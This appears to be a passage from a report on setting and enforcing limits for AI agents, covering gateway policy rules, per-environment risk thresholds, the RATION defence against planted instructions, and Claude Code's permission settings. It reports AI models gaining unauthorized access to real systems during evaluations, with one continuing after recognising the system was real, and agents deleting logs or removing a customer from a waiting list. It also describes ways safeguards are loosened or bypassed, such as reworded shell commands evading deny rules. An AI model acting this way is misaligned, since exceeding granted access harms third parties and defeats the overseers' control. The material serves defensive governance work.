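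The numbers are not yet real probabilities either. The paper acknowledges that they are severity ratings that nobody has checked against actual violations, and it reports no experiments. Its practical advice depends less on the scores, because it predicts that most rules will be yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has approved anything yet. Kaptein also works at Kyvvu, a company building a similar system.

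AWS has built rules of this yes-or-no kind. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a new language, Dogwood, in which a Cedar rule can also refer to the agent's earlier calls. Suppose the retailer gives its agent two more tools, one for looking up customers and one for sending email outside the company. Following the patterns in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, it could forbid an outside email within 24 hours of a lookup:

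```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"EmailTarget___send_external",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<production-gateway-arn>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"CustomerTarget___read_record"::request{
    eventResource: resource
  }
};
```

If the agent emails a supplier and then looks up a customer, both calls go through. If it looks up the customer first, the gateway refuses the email. But it also refuses an email to that same customer about a late parcel. One of AWS's examples suggests a better rule, which permits a bank transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier in the session. The retailer could likewise permit an email only to the address that the lookup returned, although the email might still contain somebody else's details.

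Dogwood can also add up amounts, so the retailer could fix the gap in the refund rule by capping the total for each order. But the rule has to count the right events. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, total transfers are capped at $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero and all three go through. Changing one word so that the rule adds up requests makes the engine refuse the third.

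These rules are harder to run than plain Cedar. Somebody has to store the agent's history, protect it and make sure its timestamps are right. The engine takes longer as the history grows, and the software that finds contradictions in Cedar rules can't analyze conditions about earlier events. The history also covers only one session, and the calling software chooses the number that identifies it. A new session starts from zero, and AWS warns that such a limit won't hold against a caller who controls that number. The retailer's software, never the model, should therefore assign the number, and the payment system should also have a daily cap.

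An AWS example shows how to make an approval valid for only one use, but it uses a balance lookup in place of the approval, and an agent could do that itself. A real approval has to come from a person through a system the agent can't operate.

### Incomplete lists, unclear intent and blocked work

None of these works measures how often such rules prevent harm or get in the way, so the objections have to be settled by argument and local testing.

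Engineers can't list everything an agent might do, but if the gateway refuses calls by default, they need to list only what they want to allow. This works badly when a single tool can do almost anything. A migration script that the agent runs in staging could use the contractor's forgotten token to delete the live database, while the gateway records one permitted call to the migration tool. Kaptein and colleagues accept that their approach can't detect a violation buried inside a script. They recommend keeping agents from running code in high-risk settings, or confining the code to a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to anything else. The gateway isn't enough on its own, so the retailer could also run staging scripts on a machine that can't connect to the internet, which would prevent this deletion.

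Rules also can't capture what somebody meant. A $90 refund for the wrong order satisfies every condition in the retailer's Cedar rule. A better rule could require the order number to match the one on the support ticket, as in AWS's bank account example. That would stop the oven refund even if the oven had cost $90. It wouldn't help if the customer had typed the wrong order number, or if there was no faulty order and the employee wanted to give $20 as an apology for a rude driver.

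Cheng and colleagues would send such cases to a language model that judges the context. Kaptein and colleagues want the policy to stay deterministic, but would let a model's verdict count as one more step in the path. The two positions are compatible if the model can only add restrictions. For example, it could block a refund that the rules permit because the conversation looks wrong, but it could not approve one that the rules refuse. An attacker who fooled the model could then do only what the rules already allowed.

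Managers will most often hear the objection that the rules block useful work, as the $100 limit does with the $140 refund for the mixer. Kaptein and colleagues account for this in their goal, which is to get as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping expected violations under a fixed budget. Blocking every action would meet that budget, but the agents would get no work done. They suggest first running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and AWS's *Temporal policies* describes such a mode for Dogwood rules. The retailer could run the $100 limit this way for a few weeks, with employees still approving each refund, and count how many correct refunds it would have blocked.

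If the count is high, somebody will want to loosen the rule, and rules are also easy to loosen by accident. In another of AWS's examples, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, except on limited editions. An engineer adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old rule would have refused. AWS's software compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive, which a person reading the change could easily miss.

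## Set risk thresholds for each environment

The retailer's rules already differ by environment. The agent may run a migration in staging without asking, while the gateway blocks the same script in production. Few engineers would object to this, but nobody has worked out how much more dangerous production is, or what would have to change before the agent could run a migration there.

A migration that deletes the customer table is a disaster in production but only a nuisance in development, so a limit based only on the command will be too strict for one environment or too loose for the other. If it is strict enough for production, engineers will often have to approve harmless changes to test data.

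### Facts that move the threshold

"Production" is shorthand for several facts about an action, and each of them can change the potential harm by itself. The retailer might sort them like this:

| Fact | Looser limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Live or test system | Restart search in staging | Restart search in the live shop |
| Sensitivity of the data | Export product prices | Export customers' addresses |
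| Destination | Save a sales report in a private staff folder | Post the same report on a public page |
| Reversibility | Change a setting that the code repository can restore | Email a customer |
| People affected | Correct one customer's address | Reformat 1.2 million addresses |
| Timing | Edit checkout settings on a quiet Tuesday | Edit them during a freeze before a holiday sale |

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It recommends requiring a person's approval where a mistake would do serious harm, such as when resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the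 system should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. The guidance also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of what the retailer has in mind.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, separates factors that make a mistake worse from factors that make one more likely. Access to outside systems is on both lists, because an agent can leak data to those systems and pick up malicious instructions from them.

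It's easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. If the agent prices the $1,400 oven at $140, the retailer can restore the old price in a minute, but 50 people may already have bought one. IMDA gives sales and contracts as examples of changes that are hard to reverse because they create obligations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent runs, also lists the outside effects that remain after a restore as a distinct problem, to be measured separately.

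A test system can also contain real data. If the retailer's engineers copied the live customer table into staging to make rehearsals realistic, a leak from staging would harm the same 1.2 million people. Timing also affects the damage and the chance of a quick repair. An hour without checkout costs about $23,400 on average and could cost several times that during a holiday sale. At three in the morning it costs less, but the engineer who could fix it may be asleep. During a freeze, the threshold for live changes is zero, so the gateway blocks them all.

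Dayos, a Singapore software company, used facts like these to set tiers for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes.

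Dayos classifies the first 60% as fully reversible, but that group includes requests for access. A company can withdraw access that its agent granted by mistake, but if nobody notices until the next audit, somebody may already have read confidential files.

### A table of autonomy by environment

Kubernetes is software that runs and manages programs across many machines. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes these limits for agents that operate it:

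| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (suggest a change, or show what it would do) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Refuse |

The row for proposals lets the agent do useful work in production but not change anything there. The retailer's migration rule works the same way.

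Letting an agent read production data without approval is riskier, because nobody can undo a leak of customer records. Podala Narasimha relies on other controls, including tools that remove passwords and personal data from their results before the agent receives them. An organisation that copies the table without those controls should split the row, so that the agent can read error logs freely but has to ask before it reads customer records.

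A deletion meant for a test system can hit a live one, as happened at PocketOS. This is the best argument for requiring approval for deletions in development, even though the requirement looks excessive because engineers delete test data all the time.

The paper's sample code doesn't match the table. One rule prevents agents from deleting workloads (running programs) in any environment, although the table allows deletions with approval in development and staging. Another requires approval for restarts in areas whose names begin with "prod-". The sample has no rule for other restarts, so it blocks them by default, even in development, where the table lets them run automatically.

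Both mismatches err on the side of safety, but a hurried fix to the restart rule could be dangerous. If an engineer allowed restarts wherever the name doesn't begin with "prod-", a live payment system called "payments-live" would count as a test system. It would be safer to list the test systems by name and treat everything else as production.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how much harm these tiers prevent or how many approvals they generate, so the table is one engineer's judgment. The table also doesn't distinguish between services in production, so restarting search has the same limit as restarting checkout.

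*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with finer-grained approval rules. By default, its agents may change files in the user's own project folders but need approval to change anything outside them. They also need approval to submit a workflow (a chain of computing jobs), even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Similarly, the retailer could let its agent edit product page wording but require approval to change checkout settings.

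### An expected-loss rule

A table of tiers still leaves somebody to decide which actions belong in which tier. A short calculation can help. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers, and it uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- L is the loss if it is wrong and nobody recovers anything.
- r is the share of that loss that the retailer can recover.
- q is the chance that a review catches the error.
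- c is the cost of one review.

After recovery, a wrong action costs L·(1 − r). The action is wrong with probability p, so the expected loss without review is p·L·(1 − r). A review prevents a share q of that loss, so it pays when:

```
p · q · L · (1 − r) > c
```

The reviewer misses the other errors, which leaves this residual risk:

```
p · (1 − q) · L · (1 − r)
```

The retailer should also set a tolerance for residual risk, because a review can be worth its cost and still leave too much danger.

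Suppose one migration in 500 is bad, so p is 0.2%. A reviewer catches half of the bad ones, and each review takes 15 minutes and costs $20. The retailer tolerates $50 of residual risk per migration.

| | Staging | Production | Production with better recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if wrong (L) | $2,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Share recoverable (r) | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Expected loss without review | $0.40 | $400 | $40 |
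| Loss that review prevents | $0.20 | $200 | $20 |
| Residual risk after review | $0.20 | $200 | $20 |
| Decision | Allow without review | Refuse | Allow without review |

In staging, the retailer would spend $20 on review to prevent an expected loss of 20 cents. In production, the review is well worth $20 because it prevents $200 of expected loss, but the remaining $200 is four times the tolerance, so an approval gate alone doesn't make this migration acceptable. The reviewer would have to catch 87.5% of the bad scripts, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that even 50% is optimistic. Three reviewers who each caught half would reduce the expected loss to $50, but only if they missed errors independently, and people who read the same summary often miss the same ones.

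Better recovery reduces the expected loss much faster. Suppose the engineers take a full copy of the database just before each migration, store it outside the hosting account and practise restoring it. If that raises the recoverable share from 50% to 95%, the expected loss falls to $40 before anyone reviews the script, and a review would then save exactly what it costs.

With the same p, q and c, the retailer can turn the rule into thresholds for the unrecoverable loss, L·(1 − r). Review is worth its cost above $20,000, and above $50,000 the residual risk exceeds the tolerance even after review. The agent could therefore run a migration alone up to $20,000 and request human review between $20,000 and $50,000. The gateway would block anything higher. The unrecoverable loss is $200 in staging and $200,000 in production, though better recovery would reduce the production figure to $20,000.

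*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for deciding when a person should check a value that software has read from a document. It compares the cost of accepting the value with the cost of checking it, and concludes that no single confidence threshold is best for every field, because errors have different consequences. It also notes that a realistic model might have to include queues, differences in reviewers' skill and errors that reviewers introduce. The retailer's rule omits all three, along with the cost of rejecting a correct migration.

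### Where averages mislead

The $400 expected loss in the production example is an average over 499 migrations that cost nothing and one that costs $200,000, which the retailer could probably survive. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $40 million has an expected loss of $40, the same as the migration with better recovery, but it could close the company. The retailer therefore also needs a cap on the worst loss it will accept from one action, however unlikely that loss seems, and any sensible cap would rule out deleting the database and every backup.

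Nobody at the retailer knows that p is 0.2%, either. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that, the engineers would have to see about 1,500 migrations in a row without an error, which would take more than 14 years at two migrations a week. They could ask experienced colleagues for estimates instead, but people disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

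An error in a risk estimate matters only if it changes the decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine probability estimates, illustrates this with a simplified rule that assumes review always prevents the loss from a faulty answer. If a review costs 20% of that loss, an answer with a 30% chance of being faulty should go to a reviewer. Estimating that chance at 25% would lead to the same decision, but estimating it at 15% would let the answer through without review.

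The retailer can check its decisions this way. At the original 50% recovery, reviewing a production migration is worth the cost whenever p is above 0.02%, so the guess of 0.2% could be ten times too high without changing the decision. In staging, review is worth the cost only if p exceeds 20%. With better recovery, the decision for production is much more sensitive to p. If p is 0.3% instead of 0.2%, the expected loss rises from $40 to $60 and exceeds the tolerance. An engineer who wants to let the agent run the migration alone should recalculate the expected loss with p several times higher.

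An attack can also change p suddenly. One migration in 500 may go wrong in ordinary use, but if someone plants malicious instructions in text the agent reads, its next ten actions may all be harmful.

Small risks also add up. If each migration carries an expected loss of $40, ten a week carry an expected loss of $400, or more than $20,000 a year. Over 500 migrations, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 63%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this repeated exposure and suggests measuring the hazard each time something could go wrong, as well as whether the whole task fails.

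The total can grow faster than the number of actions if errors spread. For example, the agent might misread a supplier's price list and then use the wrong prices in every quote it sends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect. In its example, an unreviewed action causes about a third as much expected harm as a review costs. The cheapest choice is to review about a fifth of actions if errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next, and none if they don't. The share depends on how fast errors spread, which the retailer would have to estimate.

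A policy that sets a tolerance for each action therefore also needs a limit on total expected loss. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, requires the decision to cover simultaneous actions, their sequence and the total exposure. The retailer could add a weekly budget of $200 in expected loss, enough for five production migrations at $40 each. A person would then have to decide whether a sixth migration was worth exceeding the budget before the agent ran it.

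### RATION: limits on a whole task

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the AI search company Perplexity, tests cumulative limits on agents. It gives the example of an agent that has permission for each restart of a service but restarts it so often that the service stays unavailable.

RATION builds a policy for each task from the user's request and records of similar tasks. A language model extracts explicit limits from the request, such as the permitted recipient of an email, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. The records supply a list of the tools that such tasks normally use, and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of earlier harmless runs, so about one ordinary run in 20 would cross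 it.

An ordinary program then checks each call and keeps the counts. It blocks a call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would cross a behavioural threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider whether the user's request requires it. The program also multiplies that threshold by 1.5 so that it doesn't interrupt the agent again at the same level of activity. The agent can propose the call again if it still considers the call necessary.

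These increases compound. If a task starts with a threshold of 8 changes, the threshold rises to 12 after one intervention, 18 after two, and about 461 after ten, or 58 times the original. A persistent agent could reach that level after ten prompts to reconsider, all addressed to the agent itself. The explicit limits don't rise, so a cap of three emails stays at three.

Du and colleagues designed this response for automated tests with nobody present, and they expect a live product to ask the user what to do. The retailer should also set a fixed ceiling that interventions cannot raise, or hand the task to a person after the second intervention.

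The researchers tested RATION on four benchmarks, each a set of simulated tasks in which attackers try to make the agent do something the user doesn't want.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
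| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

When they weren't under attack, the agents completed about as many tasks with RATION as without it. The largest drop was from 68.3% to 63.3% on AgentDyn, well within the margin of error. One of the 13 defences compared with RATION restricts the agent's tools more severely. It let 11.2% of the DTap attacks succeed, but the agent using it completed only 27.3% of the tasks under attack.

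Most of the protection came from the explicit limits. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. The list of permitted tools then reduced it to 5.9%, and the thresholds learned from past behaviour to 1.4%. But the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds made no difference to successful attacks, though the agent completed slightly more work. The experiments therefore support fixed limits on totals more strongly than learned thresholds.

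Attackers who knew how RATION worked and could adjust their attempts succeeded in up to 15.7% of the telecom tasks, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's standard attacks. All their successes relied on altered descriptions of the agent's tools, and a safeguard that restored the original descriptions reduced the figure to 1.2%.

RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one scenario, an agent requested a web page, got a page-not-found error, and often went on to search places the user hadn't authorized. It behaved unsafely in 83.3% of runs without a defence, 25% with the best competing defence and none with RATION.

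All of this took place in simulations. The behavioural thresholds also count actions without weighing the harm, so correcting a postcode and deleting a database each count as one call that changes data. The retailer could instead assign each action an expected loss, such as $0.40 for a migration in staging and $40 for one in production, and stop the agent when the total reaches the weekly budget. If the retailer also learns thresholds from past runs, it should keep separate records for each environment. Otherwise, an agent that makes 200 harmless changes an hour in development would lead to a threshold far too loose for the live shop.

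Du and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs representative records of past tasks and has less to check when a tool accepts free-form commands. The retailer's migration tool accepts such commands.

### When the environment label is wrong

All these limits depend on somebody knowing which environment an action will reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which nobody did. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills with an outside partner, Irregular, and told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

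Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. They affected three organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised each time that the system was real but didn't stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to reach more of its systems. It had considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it wasn't.
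- An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic is the main source for these events, and the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) attributes the findings to the company's own post. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About one in 23,500 runs was affected, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that this disclosure and a similar one from OpenAI nine days earlier don't establish an industry pattern. The research model, the newest of the three, behaved better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from this because the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

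Anthropic had also run the models in these tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring, because it wanted to measure what they could do and the environment was supposed to be closed. The models therefore had weaker safeguards than its public products when they reached real systems. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

The same mistake would make the retailer's estimate for staging too low. Suppose the agent runs a script that empties the customer table before a rehearsal. The script is right for staging but certain to do harm in production. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching production, where the unrecoverable loss is $200,000, the expected loss is $200 instead of $0.40. That chance would have to be no more than one in 4,000 to keep the expected loss within the $50 tolerance.

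Deletions in test systems should be taken seriously because a production system may be mislabeled as a test system. A person's approval may not catch the mistake. If the approval screen shows "delete customer table, staging", the reviewer is relying on the same wrong label as the agent.

A technical separation is more reliable. The retailer should give the agent a staging key that production systems reject, and block network connections from staging to the live shop. Its engineers can test the separation by trying to reach the live database, the payment system and the public internet from staging. Every attempt should fail, and the engineers should repeat the test whenever somebody changes the network. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before its tests, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped it find its own problem sooner.

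The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. For the retailer, the gateway should apply the production limits whenever it can't determine which environment a call will reach. The retailer shouldn't rely on the agent to notice, because only one of Anthropic's three models stopped after working out that its target was real, and it had already broken in by then.

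## Decide who sets the limits and who may loosen them

The retailer's $100 refund limit, $50 tolerance for each migration and $200 weekly budget depend on who chooses them. A support manager with 200 customers waiting would probably raise the refund limit, while the head of payments, who has to explain the losses, might lower it.

### Who can limit an agent

Six parties can set limits, and each has different powers, knowledge and incentives.

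| Party | What it can set | What it knows | Its incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves and what it refuses | Failures across many customers, but little about any one of them | Sells more if agents can work alone, but a scandal costs it trust |
| Maker of the agent tool | Default settings, approval screens, automatic checks | How people use the tool | Loses customers if the tool interrupts them too often |
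| Infrastructure provider | What each key permits, delays on deletion, backups | Which requests arrive, but seldom why | Wants automation to be easy, and may not pay for a customer's lost data |
| Deploying organisation | The policy, the agent's keys, the network | Its own data, customers and live systems | Keeps the savings and bears many of the losses |
| User | The task, and often the permission settings | What they meant | Wants to finish the job |
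| Government | Laws, penalties, advice | Incidents that people report | Answers to the public, but changes laws slowly |

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and also makes Claude Code, and a retailer that builds its own agent is both toolmaker and deployer.

People inside the deploying organisation also disagree about limits. The board can decide how much the company is willing to lose, but it won't know which key opens which database. Risk and security staff know what an attacker could do with each key. They get no credit when the agent issues a refund quickly, so they tend to prefer strict limits. The system owner, who runs the agent day to day, knows which limits get in the way and wants the agent to get more done.

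Perhaps none of these people represents the person an agent harms. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. That customer had no say in the agent's limits. The gym and its booking company were in the best position to protect the customer, because a check in the booking system would apply to every member's agent.

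### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic documents Claude Code's settings in enough detail to show who controls each limit. The tool has two kinds of check, permission rules and a classifier. Permission rules deny a command, ask the user about it or allow it. According to Anthropic's permissions guide, Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. In auto mode, the classifier judges most of the riskier actions that the rules haven't settled.

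Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's instructions as a fixed template with three parts that customers can edit. The fixed instructions, which are the same for every customer, cover how to work out what an action would really do and whether the user authorized it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the script's contents. If a user asks "can we fix this?", the classifier should not treat the question as authorization.

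The editable parts list what the customer trusts, what the classifier should block, and which exceptions it should make. Anthropic supplies defaults for all three, including more than twenty block rules. The block rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, bypassing review, and changing the agent's own permission settings.

By default, the classifier trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online repositories connected to it, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. It would block the retailer's agent from saving a sales report to the company's own cloud storage until somebody listed that storage as trusted. Anthropic can't make this decision for the retailer because it doesn't know which storage the retailer owns.

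Customers write these entries in ordinary English, as if describing their systems to a new engineer. That's easier than writing Cedar, but a model has to interpret them. An entry such as "our suppliers' servers are fine" could cover far more than its author meant.

Customers can loosen a limit by accident with one of these settings. By default, the classifier treats any server with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. If a customer lists particular servers, that list replaces the name test. A retailer that listed only "payments-live" could therefore remove the extra protection from "checkout-prod".

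Administrators can impose managed settings on every developer in the organisation. Anthropic's settings reference also lists user, project and local settings files. The table shows how much a developer can still change.

| Limit | Who sets it | Can a developer loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the classifier judges actions and consent | Anthropic | Only by leaving auto mode |
| Soft block, such as on live deployments | Anthropic or administrators | Yes, with a personal exception or an explicit request |
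| Hard block, such as on leaking data | Anthropic or administrators | Not with an exception or a request |
| Deny rule in managed settings | Administrators | No |
| Whether bypass mode or auto mode is available | Administrators, in managed settings | No |

Developers can't remove entries from managed settings, but they can add their own exceptions, which can override the organisation's soft block. If the retailer's security team soft-blocks live deployments, an engineer can get around the block with one sentence in her own settings file. Anthropic's guide warns that this combination of managed and developer settings is not a hard policy boundary.

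Customers can also lose Anthropic's built-in block rules by accident. If someone writes a new list and leaves out the marker that includes the defaults, the new list replaces them. Replacing the hard-block list this way removes the built-in rule against leaking data. The retailer's administrators could copy the built-in rules into managed settings, where developers can't remove them.

A managed deny rule is the firmest of these limits, but a rule for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can miss the command if the agent writes it differently. For example, a rule against "git push", which uploads code, doesn't match the same command with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the command is written. The retailer's administrators can use a deny rule to forbid uploads, but to block every upload they also need to restrict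 the agent's key or its network access.

### How users loosen the limits

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let it run shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command to an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so the two permissions are nearly equivalent.

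The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell. Or they could be shares of only the users who had written a rule, which would mean that about a quarter of all users did. Anthropic says the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments, but its figures don't show how many of those sessions ran in one, so we can't tell how many were reckless. The figures also come from a post promoting auto mode as the safer choice.

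Users can loosen a limit without opening a settings file. If a developer clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. This is usually harmless for a test command, but for a deployment script it gives the agent a lasting permission that no policy owner has approved. Permission to edit files ends with the session. According to IMDA's case study, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, also limits approval for file edits to one session but makes approval for a shell command permanent for that project or command.

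People understandably switch off approval prompts, since they approve nearly all of them anyway. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. An organisation that sets a very strict limit and lets users switch it off may end up with less control than one that sets a moderate limit.

Auto mode reverses some of this loosening by ignoring the broad rules that would let commands skip the classifier. Those rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

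Anthropic also changed the default so that, from 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless somebody had pinned another setting. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise administrators will get an email before the default changes for their organisations.

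The vendor's default is the policy for anyone who never opens the settings. A small company on Anthropic's Team plan may have switched from human approval to an automated check without any manager deciding to switch. The change may well make that company safer, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

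Administrators can use managed settings to give employees auto mode or turn it off. Garner Health used them to give it to all 550 employees. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists a stricter option under which only the organisation's permission rules apply, so developers can't write their own. But this also stops a careful developer from adding a deny rule.

### Central and local control

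Central control makes sense because the person who loosens a limit often doesn't bear the consequences. If a support employee raises the refund limit to clear a queue, the loss appears in another department's accounts the next month. Central rules are also more consistent. IMDA points out that safeguards written in prompts tend to vary between users, whereas an organisation can define and enforce system-level safeguards the same way for everyone.

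But people closer to the work know more about it. The security team may not realise that the $100 limit blocks every refund for a popular $140 mixer. Central approval also takes time, and an engineer who has to wait three days for permission to restart search in staging might give the agent her own login instead.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five risk levels according to factors such as what they can do and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an established impact assessment, and those at the higher levels get a review by the people responsible for the company's overall systems. MSD was still building software to enforce its policies on the most autonomous agents when IMDA published the case study. The case study shows that a large company can organise decisions this way, but it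 doesn't show how well the method works because it gives no figures on delays or prevented harm.

For the retailer, a fixed maximum set by the company is safer than letting each team set its own limits. Each team can still choose a stricter limit. The support team could lower the refund limit to $50 for requests from new employees, but it couldn't raise it above $100. IMDA similarly suggests that users could set their own approval boundaries in addition to the organisation's.

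IMDA also advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. An example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows why. An agent that installs security patches has broad access to a company's files. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

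The retailer's refund rule has the same weakness. It checks only the agent's name and the amount, so it treats a temporary worker's request the same as one from the head of payments. The software should also send the employee's verified identity to the gateway. The gateway should then allow only actions that both the employee and the agent are permitted to take.

### Developer and deployer responsibility

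The retailer can't retrain Claude. If the model tends to use keys that nobody gave it, Anthropic has to fix that, and one fix would help thousands of companies, including many with no security staff. This is a strong reason to hold developers responsible for how their models behave and what their tools permit by default.

The deployer chose the task, gave the agent access and keeps the savings. No model developer could have known that a contractor had left a hosting token in the retailer's configuration file. If the developer had to pay for every loss, the retailer would have less reason to remove that token or keep good backups.

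Anthropic leaves part of the decision to its customers. In its post on auto mode, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That is sensible advice, but each customer has to decide which changes are high-stakes, and a customer who never reads the post will miss the advice.

IMDA says organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. It advises them to agree in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If a vendor doesn't provide adequate controls, such as keys with narrow permissions and logs of tool calls, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less to do. By default, MSD restricts agents built into vendors' products to those vendors' own systems.

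A mid-sized retailer probably can't negotiate much with a large AI company, but it doesn't need the company's agreement to choose another product or give the agent fewer permissions.

It seems best to divide responsibility for a harm according to who could most easily have prevented it. In the PocketOS case, Railway and PocketOS could each have prevented most of the damage, so holding only one responsible would have given the other less reason to take precautions. But shared responsibility works only if the parties agree on their duties in advance.

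### What public bodies ask, and what binds

Two official documents from 2026 give organisations advice on dividing this authority. Neither creates a legal duty or a penalty.

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026, which IMDA had developed. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance and emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. Under the framework, organisations should choose suitable uses and limit each agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment. They should also specify which points require a person's approval, test and control the agent throughout its life, and train its users.

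IMDA updated the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version separates companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications on them, because each controls different things. It also suggests how to divide responsibility within an organisation:

- Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can reach.
- Product teams build, test and monitor the agents.
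- Cybersecurity teams define the minimum safeguards and look for weaknesses.
- Users follow the policy and report problems.

PwC Singapore divides the work in a similar way for agents that draft reports. A use-case owner is accountable for responsible use, a development team builds the system and manages changes, and the people who use the drafts check them. The technology risk team advises on controls, but it's unclear from the case study whether that team can veto a deployment. The retailer should put in writing whether its security team can, because a team that can only advise may be overruled whenever a deadline is at stake.

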